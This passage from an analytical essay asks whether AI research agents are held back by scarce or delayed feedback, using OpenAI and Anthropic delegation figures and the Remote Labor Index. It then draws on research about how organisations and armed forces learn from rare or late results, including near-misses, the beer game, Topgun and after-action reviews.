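Twelve minutes sounds odd beside a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours. The two are compatible because OpenAI's success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. Suppose the tasks in each band take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the middle of each band on a scale of doublings), and draw METR's type of curve through the two success rates. The horizons are then:

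| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

These figures are rough, because two points aren't enough to check the curve's shape, and the 80% horizons are far below the shortest tasks in the data. But 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than in the forecasts. These figures support that at 80%, where the horizon rose by less than a third in seven months. At 50%, the horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's benchmark trend.

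There is also a gap at 50%. By November, the best models' horizon on METR's tests was about a working week, roughly 18 times the 2.2 hours estimated here. So Naam seems right that benchmark horizons don't carry over to this kind of work, but the size of the gap and how fast it grows depend heavily on the choice of 80%.

As in METR's tests, an 80% horizon can fall when agents get better at long tasks. If agents had succeeded at 30% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, their 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes instead of 16.

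### Requests that nobody could fulfil

Another objection to Naam's comparison is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to speed up a program that is already as fast as the hardware allows, or to reproduce a result that was a fluke. METR's collection should contain few such tasks, because METR takes its human times from people who succeeded.

If a fraction $q$ of requests is impossible at every length, and the agent succeeds at the others with probability $S(t)$, then

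$$\text{measured success} = (1-q)\,S(t)$$

When a fifth of requests are impossible, even a perfect agent can't score above 80%. Applying the formula to OpenAI's October figures shows how much the horizons on the remaining tasks depend on $q$:

| Share of requests assumed impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 15% | 3.5 hours | 34 minutes |
| 40% | 7.4 hours | 2.4 hours |

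If 15% of requests are impossible, the correction doubles the 80% horizon, which leaves most of a 33-fold gap. If 40% are impossible, it raises the horizon about ninefold and removes most of the gap. It seems unlikely that 40% of requests are ones no one could fulfil. That share is less implausible if it includes requests that are impossible only as written, such as one that refers to "the usual settings" without saying what they are. A colleague would already know the settings or ask, but an agent working alone may have no way to find out.

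The fair comparison is with a person who gets the same request and files and also can't ask questions. If skilled people completed only 70% of such tasks, an 80% horizon would reflect how researchers write requests more than what the agents can do.

### Who chooses the tasks

Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, and OpenAI cautioned that changes in those choices may account for part of the rise in success. The success rates given above were 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing serving code. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, and monitoring grew from a quarter of the tasks to half, overall success would rise from 38.5% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. The September study named monitoring as one of the uses that had grown notably since January, so a shift like this may have happened.

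An agent's success rate may also fall even though the agent has improved, because researchers who come to trust it will give it vaguer and more ambitious requests. OpenAI's researchers did delegate more in October, when the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, 62% more than in September.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to give AI agents the tasks they understand well enough to specify, and to keep the essential but hard-to-define work between those tasks. Agents' success rate on delegated tasks could then approach 100% while people remained a bottleneck. Narayanan points to software companies where AI already writes nearly all the code. These companies release features somewhat faster, but it is unclear how much their users benefit.

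Anthropic instead measures the share of all its AI research and development work that its model Claude leads. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that Claude's share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Because the total includes work that nobody delegates, Anthropic's staff can't raise the share by giving Claude only easy tasks, as they could with a success rate. However, Claude supplies some of the ratings, and leading a task under supervision is a lower standard than succeeding unassisted, which is what OpenAI measures.

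### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index avoids the problem of delegation by giving every agent the same projects, all of them real, paid freelance jobs. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in their October 2025 paper *Remote Labor Index*. An agent's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its result to be at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a score of 41.3% for the new model and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

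A score of 41.3% is closer to human level than it sounds, because evaluators would prefer the work of a second, equally skilled professional only about half the time. That professional would score above 50% only because ties count as successes.

Evaluators judge whether a client would be happy with the result, and the share of projects on which agents satisfied them rose from 2.5% to about 40% within 13 months. This is the best evidence so far against a fixed limit on what agents can do when work has no automatic test. Someone who had seen only the first figure could easily have concluded that training on checkable tasks doesn't carry over to commercial work.

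However, a freelance project suits agents in ways that a permanent job doesn't. The client has already decided what to buy, written a brief and supplied the files, and the work ends with a product that someone can inspect immediately. A lab could hire professionals to grade thousands of similar projects. The index therefore tests work where feedback is expensive more than work where it is slow. Inspecting a logo on delivery, for example, doesn't show whether it will increase the client's sales.

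The index also doesn't show how the newer agents improved. If Anthropic trained Fable 5.2 on many graded projects of this kind, the rise shows that buying feedback works. If most of the training was instead on programming and mathematics, the rise shows that skill carried over from those fields to these projects, which would be more direct evidence against the bottleneck argument.

### How to tell whether feedback is the problem

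Newsroom America cites choosing a new research direction as an example of work that is hard to train agents to do with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's records contain very little of that work and mostly cover tasks of a few hours whose results someone could establish. Agents can fail at these tasks for reasons unrelated to how much feedback they had in training. They may lack information that the researcher never wrote down, get an ambiguous request, or have no good way to check their work before submitting it.

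A company could test those explanations without training a model, by rerunning several hundred tasks that agents had failed. Some agents would get the messages and documents that the researcher had read, others a more precise request, and others a test to run before submitting. A control group would try again with no changes, because some attempts succeed by luck. If 40% of the agents given the documents succeeded, compared with 10% of the control group, missing information would explain a good part of the failures. The explanations overlap, though, because an agent with more practice on real requests might learn to look for the missing documents itself.

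Measuring the effect of scarce feedback requires a training experiment. A developer could have two copies of one model attempt the same real tasks with the same information and computing power, giving one copy the result of every attempt and the other the result of one attempt in ten. The developer would then test both on new tasks drawn at random from researchers' lists of work, so that nobody could choose easy ones for the agents. If the copy with more feedback did much better, scarce feedback was limiting the other. If both did equally well, the remaining failures would need another explanation.

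To isolate the effect of waiting, the experiment would need tasks that take people equally long but whose results arrive at different times, such as a repair that someone can test the same day and a change to a training recipe that they can judge only after a month. The two groups of tasks would also have to be about equally hard for the model at the start. Otherwise, a developer could mistake the difficulty of designing a training recipe for the effect of a late result.

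Random assignment is practical on a small scale. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave each person eight hours of active working time to make the same training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Since everyone had the same task, a change in what people delegate can't explain the difference. But the two models differ in many ways besides the feedback they had in training, and the experiment measured people working with agents rather than agents alone.

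OpenAI's researchers already produce much of the data a training experiment would need. When a researcher interrupts an agent on a six-hour task, the correction shows roughly where the work went wrong, which a pass or fail grade at the end doesn't. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, so these corrections could add up quickly. They would be most common for mistakes that a researcher can spot the same day. A poor choice of experiment may look sensible until the results arrive weeks later, and by then the researcher may not connect them with what the agent did.

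## What organisations learn from few cases

Companies, airlines and governments had to learn from results that were rare and came late before anyone trained an AI agent. A company that buys a competitor may not know for years whether that was a mistake, and Beck and Plowman (2009), in *Experiencing Rare and Unusual Events Richly*, note that the people who made the decision may have left by then. Researchers in management and psychology have studied how organisations deal with such rare and late results, and how often they draw the wrong lesson.

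In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) asked how an organisation can learn from hardly any cases. One of their examples is an airline that wants to make fatal accidents less likely but has them so rarely that it may have only one crash to study, or none. They described two strategies: experiencing the few events more richly, and simulating experience that the organisation hasn't had.

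### More from one event

A retailer that opens its first foreign shop could wait three years and record a single result, a profit or a loss. Beck and Plowman's account of the 1991 paper suggests three ways it could learn more. Staff can keep asking what each development means as it happens, instead of waiting for the consequences. The company can collect explanations from people who saw different parts of the venture, such as shop assistants and suppliers. It can also let staff disagree about what counts as success, since the finance director may want a profit while the marketing department mainly wants to know whether people in the new country recognise the brand.

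One shop could provide hundreds of observations this way, but all from one city in one year. They may make it very clear why this shop lost money but be little help in predicting whether a shop in another city would lose money.

Organisations can learn some lessons from a single case. *Experiencing the Improbable* (Lampel, Shamsie and Shapira, 2009) distinguishes between estimating the probability of a rare event and using the event to make sense of something. *Learning Through Rare Events* describes an example of the second, in which the roof collapsed at the Baltimore & Ohio Railroad Museum. While dealing with the damage, the organisation came to see itself as an attraction instead of a museum. It learned this from one collapse, whereas estimating how often such roofs fail would have required many.

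### Near-misses and histories that didn't happen

An airline that wants to reduce its accident rate can study near-collisions, which are much more common than crashes. Suppose it has 60 near-collisions a year and one in a thousand turns into a crash, or about one crash every 17 years. A new procedure halves the number of near-collisions, and with it the number of crashes. The fall from 60 to 30 near-collisions is too large to be chance, so the airline knows within a year that the procedure works. If it counted only crashes, it would need about 400 years of data from before the change and 400 from after it for the difference to be twice as large as the noise.

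The saving depends on the one-in-a-thousand figure staying the same. If the procedure prevents only the mild near-collisions, the airline's records will improve much more than its safety. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2019) proves that, without assumptions about how outcomes are distributed, no method can reliably estimate the chance of an outcome missing from the sample to within a given percentage. To learn about accidents from near-misses, an organisation has to assume that the two have the same causes.

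March and colleagues also point out that a near-miss is ambiguous. When a pilot swerves in time, the airline has evidence both that its planes get too close together and that its pilots can avoid a collision when they do, so managers can read the report as a warning or as reassurance.

The other way to simulate experience is to construct hypothetical histories, accounts of what else could have followed from the same decisions. A company whose new product sold well because a rival's factory burned down might conclude that the launch would have failed in most other versions of that year, and decide not to repeat it. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, saw an advantage in such histories, which allow a richer and less political range of interpretations than real disasters, where people are arguing about blame. But they also introduce errors, because nobody can check what would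 have happened. Analysts have to fill in the missing events from their existing beliefs about the market, which may themselves be what needs testing.

### Shared lessons and true lessons

*The Politics of Learning from Rare Events* (Rerup and Zbaracki, 2021) defines two standards that March and colleagues used to judge lessons. A lesson is reliable if it is public, stable and shared, and valid if it helps people understand, predict and control what happens. If everyone at a company agrees that a product failed because of its price, when the real cause was a faulty battery, their lesson is reliable but not valid. If only one engineer suspects the battery, that lesson is valid but not reliable, because nobody else shares it, and the company will probably make the same mistake again.

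People in an organisation can agree on a false explanation for a failure, such as that a product was priced too high. If the organisation launches many products, it will soon see cheaper ones fail too. If it has only one failure to learn from, the false explanation can last for years because no new result contradicts it.

People's interests also affect what they agree on. Levitt and March describe leaders who credit successes to their own actions and blame failures on other people or outside forces, while their opponents do the reverse. Supporters of a failed policy tend to conclude that the organisation didn't pursue it vigorously enough, and a single event can rarely prove any of these groups wrong.

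Rerup and Zbaracki traced the lessons that four groups drew from the sinking of the ferry *Estonia* in the Baltic in 1994, which killed 852 people. The new knowledge was sometimes both valid and reliable, but more often only partly so. They don't consider this a failure, because the groups took different aspects of the disaster into account, and in their model conflict between groups is essential to learning. That is plausible, since an early consensus could have led people to ignore whatever it left out. But the conclusion rests on one shipwreck, and a conflict that keeps the right explanation under consideration will also prolong support for wrong ones.

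An organisation can also fail to act on a lesson that is shared and probably true. *Organisational learning from the public health response to the COVID-19 pandemic*, an interview study, quotes a manager who said that staff shortages had come up after every earlier incident but were "never really addressed", a failure that more cases wouldn't have fixed.

### Superstitious learning

Levitt and March call learning superstitious when people feel strongly that they have learned something but are wrong about which actions led to which results. This happens easily when almost everything succeeds. Suppose that in ordinary times a good sales policy succeeds 60% of the time and a poor one 30%. About 20 trials of each are enough to make the difference twice as large as the noise. In a boom the figures might be 90% and 85%, and the same test would take about 350 trials of each. A company that happens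 to start with the poor policy will usually succeed with it, so it will keep the policy and grow more confident in it. In a slump every policy fails, so the company keeps switching between them without learning which is better.

Targets can cause the same trouble. If a company sets each year's target close to the previous year's result, whether it hits the target is nearly a matter of chance, but managers will find a reason for each hit or miss.

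Practice can then make the mistake harder to correct. An organisation gets better at whatever procedure it uses, so it may get better results from an inferior procedure it knows well than from a superior one it has barely tried. Levitt and March call this a competency trap. A firm that tests new accounting software for a week against a system its staff have used for ten years will probably do better with the old system and keep it.

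### Five aeroplanes and five takeovers

People can learn a lot from a handful of cases when the cases are alike. Levitt and March give the formula that researchers found in aircraft factories in the 1930s, where the labour cost of the $n$th airframe was roughly

$$C_n = C_1 n^{-a}$$

If $a$ is 0.32, costs fall by 20% each time cumulative production doubles, and the fifth airframe takes 40% less labour than the first.

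Companies that buy other companies usually have few past deals to learn from. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Learning by Doing in Mergers and Acquisitions* (2022) describes a sample of 20,663 acquisitions by 4,536 US firms between 1994 and 2019, or about 4.6 per firm on average. There is little sign of a learning curve, since the average correlation across many studies between a firm's acquisition experience and the performance of its next acquisition is only about 0.02.

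An average near zero can hide effects in both directions. In *The Influence of Organizational Acquisition Experience on Acquisition Performance*, Haleblian and Finkelstein (1999) studied 449 acquisitions and found a U-shaped relationship, in which performance got worse with a little experience and improved with more. *The impact of organisational and managerial acquisition experience on MA performance* (2014) dates the acquisitions to 1980 to 1992 and describes the result as evidence of a threshold that firms have to pass before experience helps. Firms also did better when a target resembled their earlier targets. A likely explanation is that a firm with one or two acquisitions behind it applies their lessons to a business where they don't fit, and only later learns to tell when they do.

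Haleblian and Finkelstein judged performance by how the buyer's share price moved around the announcement. This measure gave them a result for every deal within days, but it reflects investors' expectations. The managers had to wait to see how the deal itself turned out, and even then they often couldn't tell whether it had succeeded.

In *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions*, Zollo (2009) argues that managers making rare and complex decisions may not know whether the result was good, a more basic problem than misjudging what caused it. In a sample of US bank mergers, the more managers credited themselves with success in earlier acquisitions, the worse the merger under study performed. The effect grew as managers gained experience, but it was weaker in banks with more varied experience and in banks that systematically wrote down what they had learned.

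This is a correlation, and banks that write things down may also be better run in other ways. Todesco, summarising Zollo's work for Bocconi University, used the example of Sergio Marchionne, who had rescued the carmaker Fiat and was about to try the same with Chrysler. Chrysler also recovered. Cases like these are difficult to interpret because one more success neither refutes Zollo's warning nor shows that Marchionne had found a formula.

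Some kinds of experience seem to help. *Learning-by-doing*, the study of the 20,663 acquisitions, found that firms expanding into a new line of business did better if they had bought companies in the target's industry before. The advantage was larger in more uncertain industries, and came from choosing targets that offered greater benefits when combined with the buyer. It remained after the researchers accounted for managers' own experience. CLS Blue Sky Blog argues that knowledge of an industry helps a buyer judge what a company is worth. But the experienced buyers may include more firms that were good at acquisitions from the start, because a firm whose first purchase in an industry goes badly is less likely to make a second.

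### The missing failures

Jerker Denrell examined this kind of distortion in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). Organisations try to make up for having few cases of their own by studying other organisations, but most of those they can study are survivors.

Suppose 100 cautious companies each earn £1 million. Another 100 follow a bold strategy, with which half earn £8 million each and half lose £10 million each and close. The bold companies lose £1 million on average. A consultant who arrives a few years later finds 50 bold companies earning £8 million each and 100 cautious ones earning £1 million each, and concludes that the bold strategy is better. The failed companies are missing from the sample, so adding a thousand more survivors to the consultant's 150 cases would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Denrell showed that risky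 practices tend to look good among survivors even if they do nothing for average performance, or harm it.

The web agents that Shen and colleagues trained only on successful attempts learned to click random links for a similar reason.

Experience borrowed from other organisations also tends to contain fewer independent cases than it seems to. If nine companies copy how a tenth organises its sales staff and all ten do well in the same boom, an eleventh may count ten successes when the evidence amounts to barely one independent case. Levitt and March add that part of what an organisation learns from others is likely to be an echo of what it already knew.

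### Results that come late

John Sterman's *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989) reports an experiment with the beer game, a classroom exercise in which players get plenty of feedback but get it late. Four players act as a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. Each week they fill the orders they receive and place their own, and the beer takes three or four weeks to arrive. Storing a case costs 50 cents a week, and failing to deliver one costs a dollar. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that.

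That single change disrupted the teams' ordering. Their costs over 36 weeks averaged about $2,000, roughly ten times what they would have been under a simple, sensible ordering rule. As their stocks ran down, players ordered more beer, and when it didn't come at once they ordered more again, and then all of it arrived. Sterman fitted a decision rule to the orders and found that players took account of only about a third of the beer already on its way to them.

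When Sterman asked the players afterwards to sketch customer demand, most drew it rising and falling. Demand had changed only once, and the players had caused the swings themselves. Players of a single game are beginners, so the experiment doesn't show how much practice would help. But players who wrongly blame customers for the swings will presumably practise predicting customer demand.

In *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning*, Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman (2009) simulated four learning methods, from simple trial and error to statistical regression. Each method repeatedly divided resources between activities whose benefits arrived after a delay. Misjudging the delay seriously impeded learning with all four, including the most sophisticated.

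Suppose a hospital sends nurses on a course every other month. It treats fewer patients in those months because the nurses are away, and more in the months between because they come back more skilled. If managers assume that training works immediately, they will conclude that it reduces the number of patients treated, and ten more years of records will make them more certain. If they instead compare the number of patients treated each month with the previous month's training, they will see the benefit in the same records. The hospital therefore needs to know roughly how long the effect takes, rather than to collect more data, and the records alone may not prompt managers to look for a delay.

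Most managers also give more weight to the results they see first. *Putting the individual in the context of the organization* describes learning from feedback as short-sighted, because people notice results more readily when they are close in time and place. A factory manager who cuts maintenance sees the savings this quarter. The breakdowns come two years later, perhaps under a different manager, so the organisation may well promote the manager who made the cuts.

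### Coal mines and rockets

Organisations do still learn from rare events. In *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (2009), Peter Madsen studied accident records from US coal mines between 1983 and 2006 and found that mining companies learned from both their own accidents and those of other companies how to prevent disasters. Mines are well suited to this kind of learning because they share equipment and dangers, so a methane explosion in one is informative for hundreds of others, and investigators publish what they find. Regulators may deserve part of the credit, because US mining disasters have often led to stricter laws.

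Madsen and Vinit Desai found in *Failing to Learn?* (2010) that organisations launching rockets into orbit learned more from failures than from successes, and that what they learned from failures lasted longer. This may be partly because failures are surprising. If a rocket works 95% of the time, a success provides about 0.07 bits of information and a failure 4.3 bits, by the formula in the section on attempts. The main reason is probably that a failed launch sets off an inquiry. Engineers go through thousands of sensor readings to reconstruct the last few seconds, whereas after a success they may never discover that a seal nearly gave way. Organisations could study their successes just as closely, but few do. Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, in *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors*, review research on what failures can teach and note that people and organisations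 still tend to focus on success.

Rockets and mines are also favourable cases because their accidents have physical causes that work the same way each time. *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events* gives a more pessimistic account of learning from rare events in general. People see so many peculiarities and outside influences in an unusual event that they find reasons not to draw any lesson from it, and those who think they have nothing to learn are unlikely to learn. The article concludes that effective learning from rare events is rare, though worth the effort.

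### Credit for the early steps

A rocket inquiry works because engineers know how the parts of a launch depend on each other. Denrell, Christina Fang and Daniel Levinthal studied how an organisation could acquire this knowledge in *From T-Mazes to Labyrinths* (2004). They simulated problem solvers who had to find a long sequence of actions and got a reward only at the end, as in a maze.

As the problem solver repeats the task, it builds a mental model of how valuable each position is. As in Q-learning, credit gradually spreads back from the exit towards the entrance.

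Partial knowledge was very useful in these simulations, even if it was only the value of a few positions or one roundabout route. A drug company, for instance, may have learned that compounds that pass a certain safety test usually win approval. It can then judge its chemists by that test instead of waiting ten years for the regulator. The test is useful only to the extent that it predicts approval, but each finished project can improve the company's estimate of how well it does.

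The knowledge was also fragile. In a long sequence, what one person knows about the early steps is valuable only if somebody else knows how to continue. When the simulated organisation replaced some of its members, its performance suffered badly in the short run. Real organisations lose people all the time, and the longer a project takes, the more of them will leave before it ends. The simulated organisation could also return to the same maze repeatedly, whereas a company that makes five acquisitions in a generation faces a new problem nearly every time.

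### When to trust experience

Daniel Kahneman had studied errors of intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and others whose intuitions were impressively good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they compared their views and found that they mostly agreed. Both thought an expert's intuition deserves trust if the environment contains regular, recognisable signs of what will happen next, and if the expert has had enough practice with prompt and clear feedback to learn them. Nurses and fire commanders can meet both conditions. People who pick shares or predict distant political events don't, however much experience they have, and their confidence doesn't indicate how good they are.

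Prompt, clear feedback can still teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked each suspicion by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing hands between patients, and so spread the disease that seemed to confirm the predictions.

A long career may also provide less usable experience than it appears to, because people may draw on only a small part of it when they make a decision. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* discusses a model in which people choose whatever worked best in the past situations most similar to the present one. In this model, someone facing a gamble for the 64th time would rely on fewer than 5 of the earlier rounds shortly after a rare loss, and on about 44 after a run without losses. If the loss occurs one time in ten, there is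 a 59% chance that 5 rounds contain no loss, compared with 1% for 44 rounds.

Having few cases therefore seems to limit organisations less than one might expect. A factory learns a great deal from building five airframes, and a whole mining industry can learn something true from one explosion. In both examples, the next case resembles the last and someone can trace what caused the result. When neither condition holds, an organisation can still use a few cases to find out what might go wrong or to discard a plainly bad plan.

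Choosing between two reasonable plans is much harder. Suppose one way of selecting acquisitions succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%. A company would have to try each about 200 times for the difference to be twice the noise. At 4.6 acquisitions every 26 years, that would take more than two thousand years. The 20,663 acquisitions by all the firms would be more than enough if the deals were comparable, somebody had recorded which method each firm used, and the data still included the firms that went bankrupt.

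## What armed forces learn between wars

An officer can train for thirty years and retire without fighting a war. In a 1973 lecture, *Military Science in an Age of Peace*, the British historian Michael Howard compared peacetime planners to sailors in fog, who work out their position from the last landmark they saw and their estimated speed and direction since then. The planners' landmark is the last war, and their errors grow with every year of peace. They may notice some of these errors by watching another country's small war, but they usually learn how far off they are only when the next war starts. Howard suspected that every peacetime doctrine is wrong, and thought it mattered more how quickly a force could correct it once the fighting began.

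Armed forces still try to get some of the experience in advance through realistic exercises, structured reviews and war games. These are all forms of what March, Sproull and Tamuz called "simulating experience". A later war sometimes tests them.

### Fighter pilots over North Vietnam

The United States stopped bombing North Vietnam in late 1968 and resumed on a large scale in 1972. In between, the US Navy founded a school for fighter crews, known as Topgun, and the US Air Force had no equivalent. Angevine (2020), in *Adapting to Disruption*, gives figures for both services before and after the pause:

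| | Period | MiGs shot down | Aircraft lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy | October 1967 to October 1968 | 9 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Navy | January 1972 to January 1973 | 24 | 2 | 12 |
| Air Force | October 1967 to March 1968 | 27 | 24 | 1.1 |
| Air Force | January 1972 to January 1973 | 48 | 24 | 2 |

Whether the Air Force's ratio declined depends on the baseline. Angevine describes it as declining, but it nearly doubled from its level in the months shown here.

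The navy set up Topgun after an investigation found that its crews were badly trained for air combat. The first class graduated in April 1969. Experienced combat pilots taught the course, and students practised against aircraft similar to the MiGs in size and performance. Graduates then returned to teach their squadrons, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Topgun*. More than 200 aviators had taken the course by mid-1972. Air Force pilots, meanwhile, practised only against aircraft like their own, under strict safety limits on manoeuvring.

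If each fight had been independent, with the same chance of winning before and after, the navy's results would have shifted this far towards victories only about 2% of the time. But the fights weren't independent. A HistoryNet article by the former intelligence analyst William Sayers counts eight navy victories on a single day, 10 May 1972, and 11 victories and three losses for the rest of the war, or 3.7 to 1. With so few losses, small differences in counting also change the ratio a lot. The U.S. Naval Institute puts the navy's later ratio at 12.5 to 1, while *Making a MiG-Killer* (Hankins, 2019) puts it at 6 to 1.

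The two services also fought under different conditions. Most Air Force bombers came overland from Thailand, so North Vietnamese radar operators saw them early and could send MiGs around behind them. Navy aircraft came in from the sea, while radar ships watched for threats behind them. HistoryNet reports that 65% of the aircraft the Air Force lost were fighting from a defensive position, compared with 20% for the Navy and Marines. The Navy also met few of the more advanced MiG-21s.

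The Navy and the Air Force also differed in their missiles, though we can't fully separate this from training. The Navy had a much improved version of the heat-seeking Sidewinder, which scored 23 kills in 50 shots, and Topgun's instructors told students to prefer it to the radar-guided Sparrow, two-thirds of which malfunctioned. The Air Force used the Sparrow for 30 of its 48 kills.

The Air Force's results improved sharply during 1972 without a new school. In June and July, by Hankins's count, it shot down eight MiGs and lost 13 aircraft. In August it opened Teaball, a centre that combined radar data with intercepted enemy radio messages and warned pilots where the MiGs were. From then until October it shot down 21 MiGs and lost six aircraft, five of them while Teaball was out of order. Hankins concludes that Topgun worked but Teaball worked better. Some recovery was likely anyway after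 two such bad months, so the comparison probably overstates Teaball's effect. Air Force crews interviewed after the war ranked training first among the reasons for the navy's success. Training probably did help, but nobody can tell from these ratios how much.

The missile tests had been a much worse guide to combat. Operational tests had predicted that the Sparrow would hit 71% of the time, but in the first years of the war, crews fired about 330 and scored about 27 kills, or 8%. Angevine explains that the testers mostly fired at drones flying straight at high altitude, often with artificially strengthened radar reflections, and used missiles that staff had handled and stored with unusual care. When a test failed, the testers blamed poor maintenance or a badly run test instead of the design.

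### The first battle, in a desert

The Air Force started the Red Flag exercise after the war because research showed that most combat losses happened in a pilot's first ten missions. Its founders wanted pilots to fly those missions as practice in Nevada. CSBA, a US defence think tank, describes the same reasoning behind the US Army's National Training Center in California, where armoured units fight mock battles. If beginners' mistakes cause most losses, an army can save many lives by letting soldiers make those mistakes in training.

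The National Training Center covers an area about the size of Rhode Island. A permanent opposing force plays the enemy, lasers and detectors register hits, and experienced observers follow each unit. In 1999 the three centres of this kind cost about $1 billion a year. *Military Readiness* (1999), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that many units arrived unprepared, so the centres routinely made the battles easier, for example by restricting mines, artillery and chemical weapons. Units also had trouble acting on what they learned, because they had few chances to train at home and many soldiers soon moved to other jobs.

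Most commanders rated the training favourably, but GAO found that the army didn't know how much the training improved proficiency. The centres had collected large amounts of data without recording it in a standard form, so nobody could combine the results. Modern War Institute's *A Clearer Mirror* reports that the army still doesn't collect the data systematically, and compiles its own dataset of 56 battles from more than 500 documents. Commanders' reports of how well trained their units were had essentially no correlation (−0.009) with the scores observers gave those units in battle.

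That may mean commanders are poor judges of their own units. But the centres' staff often make the opposing force tougher for better units, which would also flatten the scores. This is sensible for teaching, since units learn little from an easy win, but it can make the results useless for measuring unless somebody records how hard each battle was.

### Eighteen minutes of discussion

Before the 1970s, umpires judged US Army exercises largely by eye. An umpire might decide whether an assault had succeeded based on the attackers' numbers, speed and noise. The senior umpire then lectured the troops on their mistakes, and the troops often resented it.

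The army replaced the lecture with the after-action review, in which the participants work out what happened, why, and how to do better. An observer leads the discussion by asking questions, and members of the opposing force can describe what they saw. Suppose the opposing force destroys a tank platoon as it crosses open ground. The crews first establish that a second platoon should have been covering them but reached its position ten minutes late. The second platoon's commander explains that the plan didn't specify which of two tracks to take. They agree that neither platoon will cross until the other reports that it is in place.

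If the company had learned only that it lost, it might have blamed the crossing, the gunnery or the whole plan. The review traces the loss to one missing instruction. Such a review depends on reliable facts, which is why the lasers mattered. The form of the record also matters, because soldiers could learn from a 15-minute replay that only two of four tanks had fired, but a table of rounds fired by each tank would show it at once.

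In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples with a total of 2,136 participants. Reviews improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 75th. They call this a 25% improvement, which matches the rise in percentile rank, not a 25% increase in output. Without three unusually large results, the average effect was 0.54. The average review took about 18 minutes, so even the smaller effect is a good result for the time spent.

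*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) found a larger effect, 0.79, across 61 studies. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the later analysis's results included attitudes such as satisfaction and confidence, as well as performance, according to QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for child welfare agencies. Reviews helped most when they used an objective record such as a video, and when team reviews dealt with the team's performance and individual reviews with the individual's.

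The analyses disagree about who should lead reviews. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found reviews with a facilitator about three times as effective as those without, but only two of their samples had no facilitator. Keiser and Arthur later found that teams did best when they led their own reviews. The earlier result was probably due to chance, given so few cases.

Many of the studies didn't assign people to reviews at random, so better teams may have been more likely to get them. Of Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's 46 samples, 40 came from simulated tasks, though the six from real work showed a similar benefit. Neither analysis tests whether reviewing this year's exercises helps an army in a war ten years later.

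### Rehearsing a war with Japan

Between the world wars, students at the US Naval War College played more than 300 war games, well over a hundred of them against Japan. They moved model ships across a marked floor, and umpires worked out the damage from tables. From 1923 to 1940 the navy also held 21 Fleet Problems, large exercises with real ships. Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in World War II, later wrote that the games had covered the war so thoroughly that only the kamikazes, pilots who deliberately crashed into ships, came as a surprise.

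Players did foresee the general course of the war. Early plans had the fleet sail straight across the Pacific to rescue the Philippines. In the games, the fleet tended to arrive damaged and short of fuel, with no base for repairs. By the mid-1930s, planners expected a slower advance from island to island, which is roughly what happened. But Nimitz was recalling the games twenty years after a war his side had won. Players who try a hundred different wars will probably play one that resembles the real war, and they will remember that one.

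Players and crews learned fastest about questions they could settle by counting or timing. Joseph Reeves, who taught tactics at the college, saw in the games that an air attack's strength depended on how many aircraft a carrier could launch at once. He then took command of the aircraft on the navy's first carrier, the *Langley*. Any sailor on deck could see whether a new method was quicker, and Reeves drilled the crew until they could handle roughly three times as many aircraft.

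The role of carriers in battle was harder to settle. In the 1929 exercise, the carrier *Saratoga* left the main fleet, approached the Panama Canal at night and launched a surprise attack before dawn. Umpires ruled that its aircraft had destroyed the locks, but that the other side had then sunk the carrier. Supporters of naval aviation could cite the first ruling and supporters of battleships could cite the second, much as managers can read a near-miss as a warning or as reassurance.

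The navy was badly wrong about weapons it hadn't tested under realistic conditions. Players in its war games knew little about Japan's long-range torpedoes or its training for night battles, and in August 1942 the Allies lost four heavy cruisers in a night attack off Savo Island. The navy also overestimated its own torpedoes. To save money, it had tested them with dummy warheads and mostly set them to pass beneath the target. In the war they ran about ten feet too deep, and their detonators often failed. The bureau responsible at first blamed the submarine captains, as the missile testers would later blame maintenance crews, and the navy didn't correct all the faults until late 1943.

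Exercises had also taught the captains to be too careful. Umpires tended to count a submarine as lost if aircraft or destroyers spotted it, so captains learned to stay deep and aim by sound. These tactics were rated highly in peacetime but sank few ships in the war. The navy replaced many captains in the first year of the war, often with younger officers who had spent less time in these exercises.

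### Lessons from Manchuria

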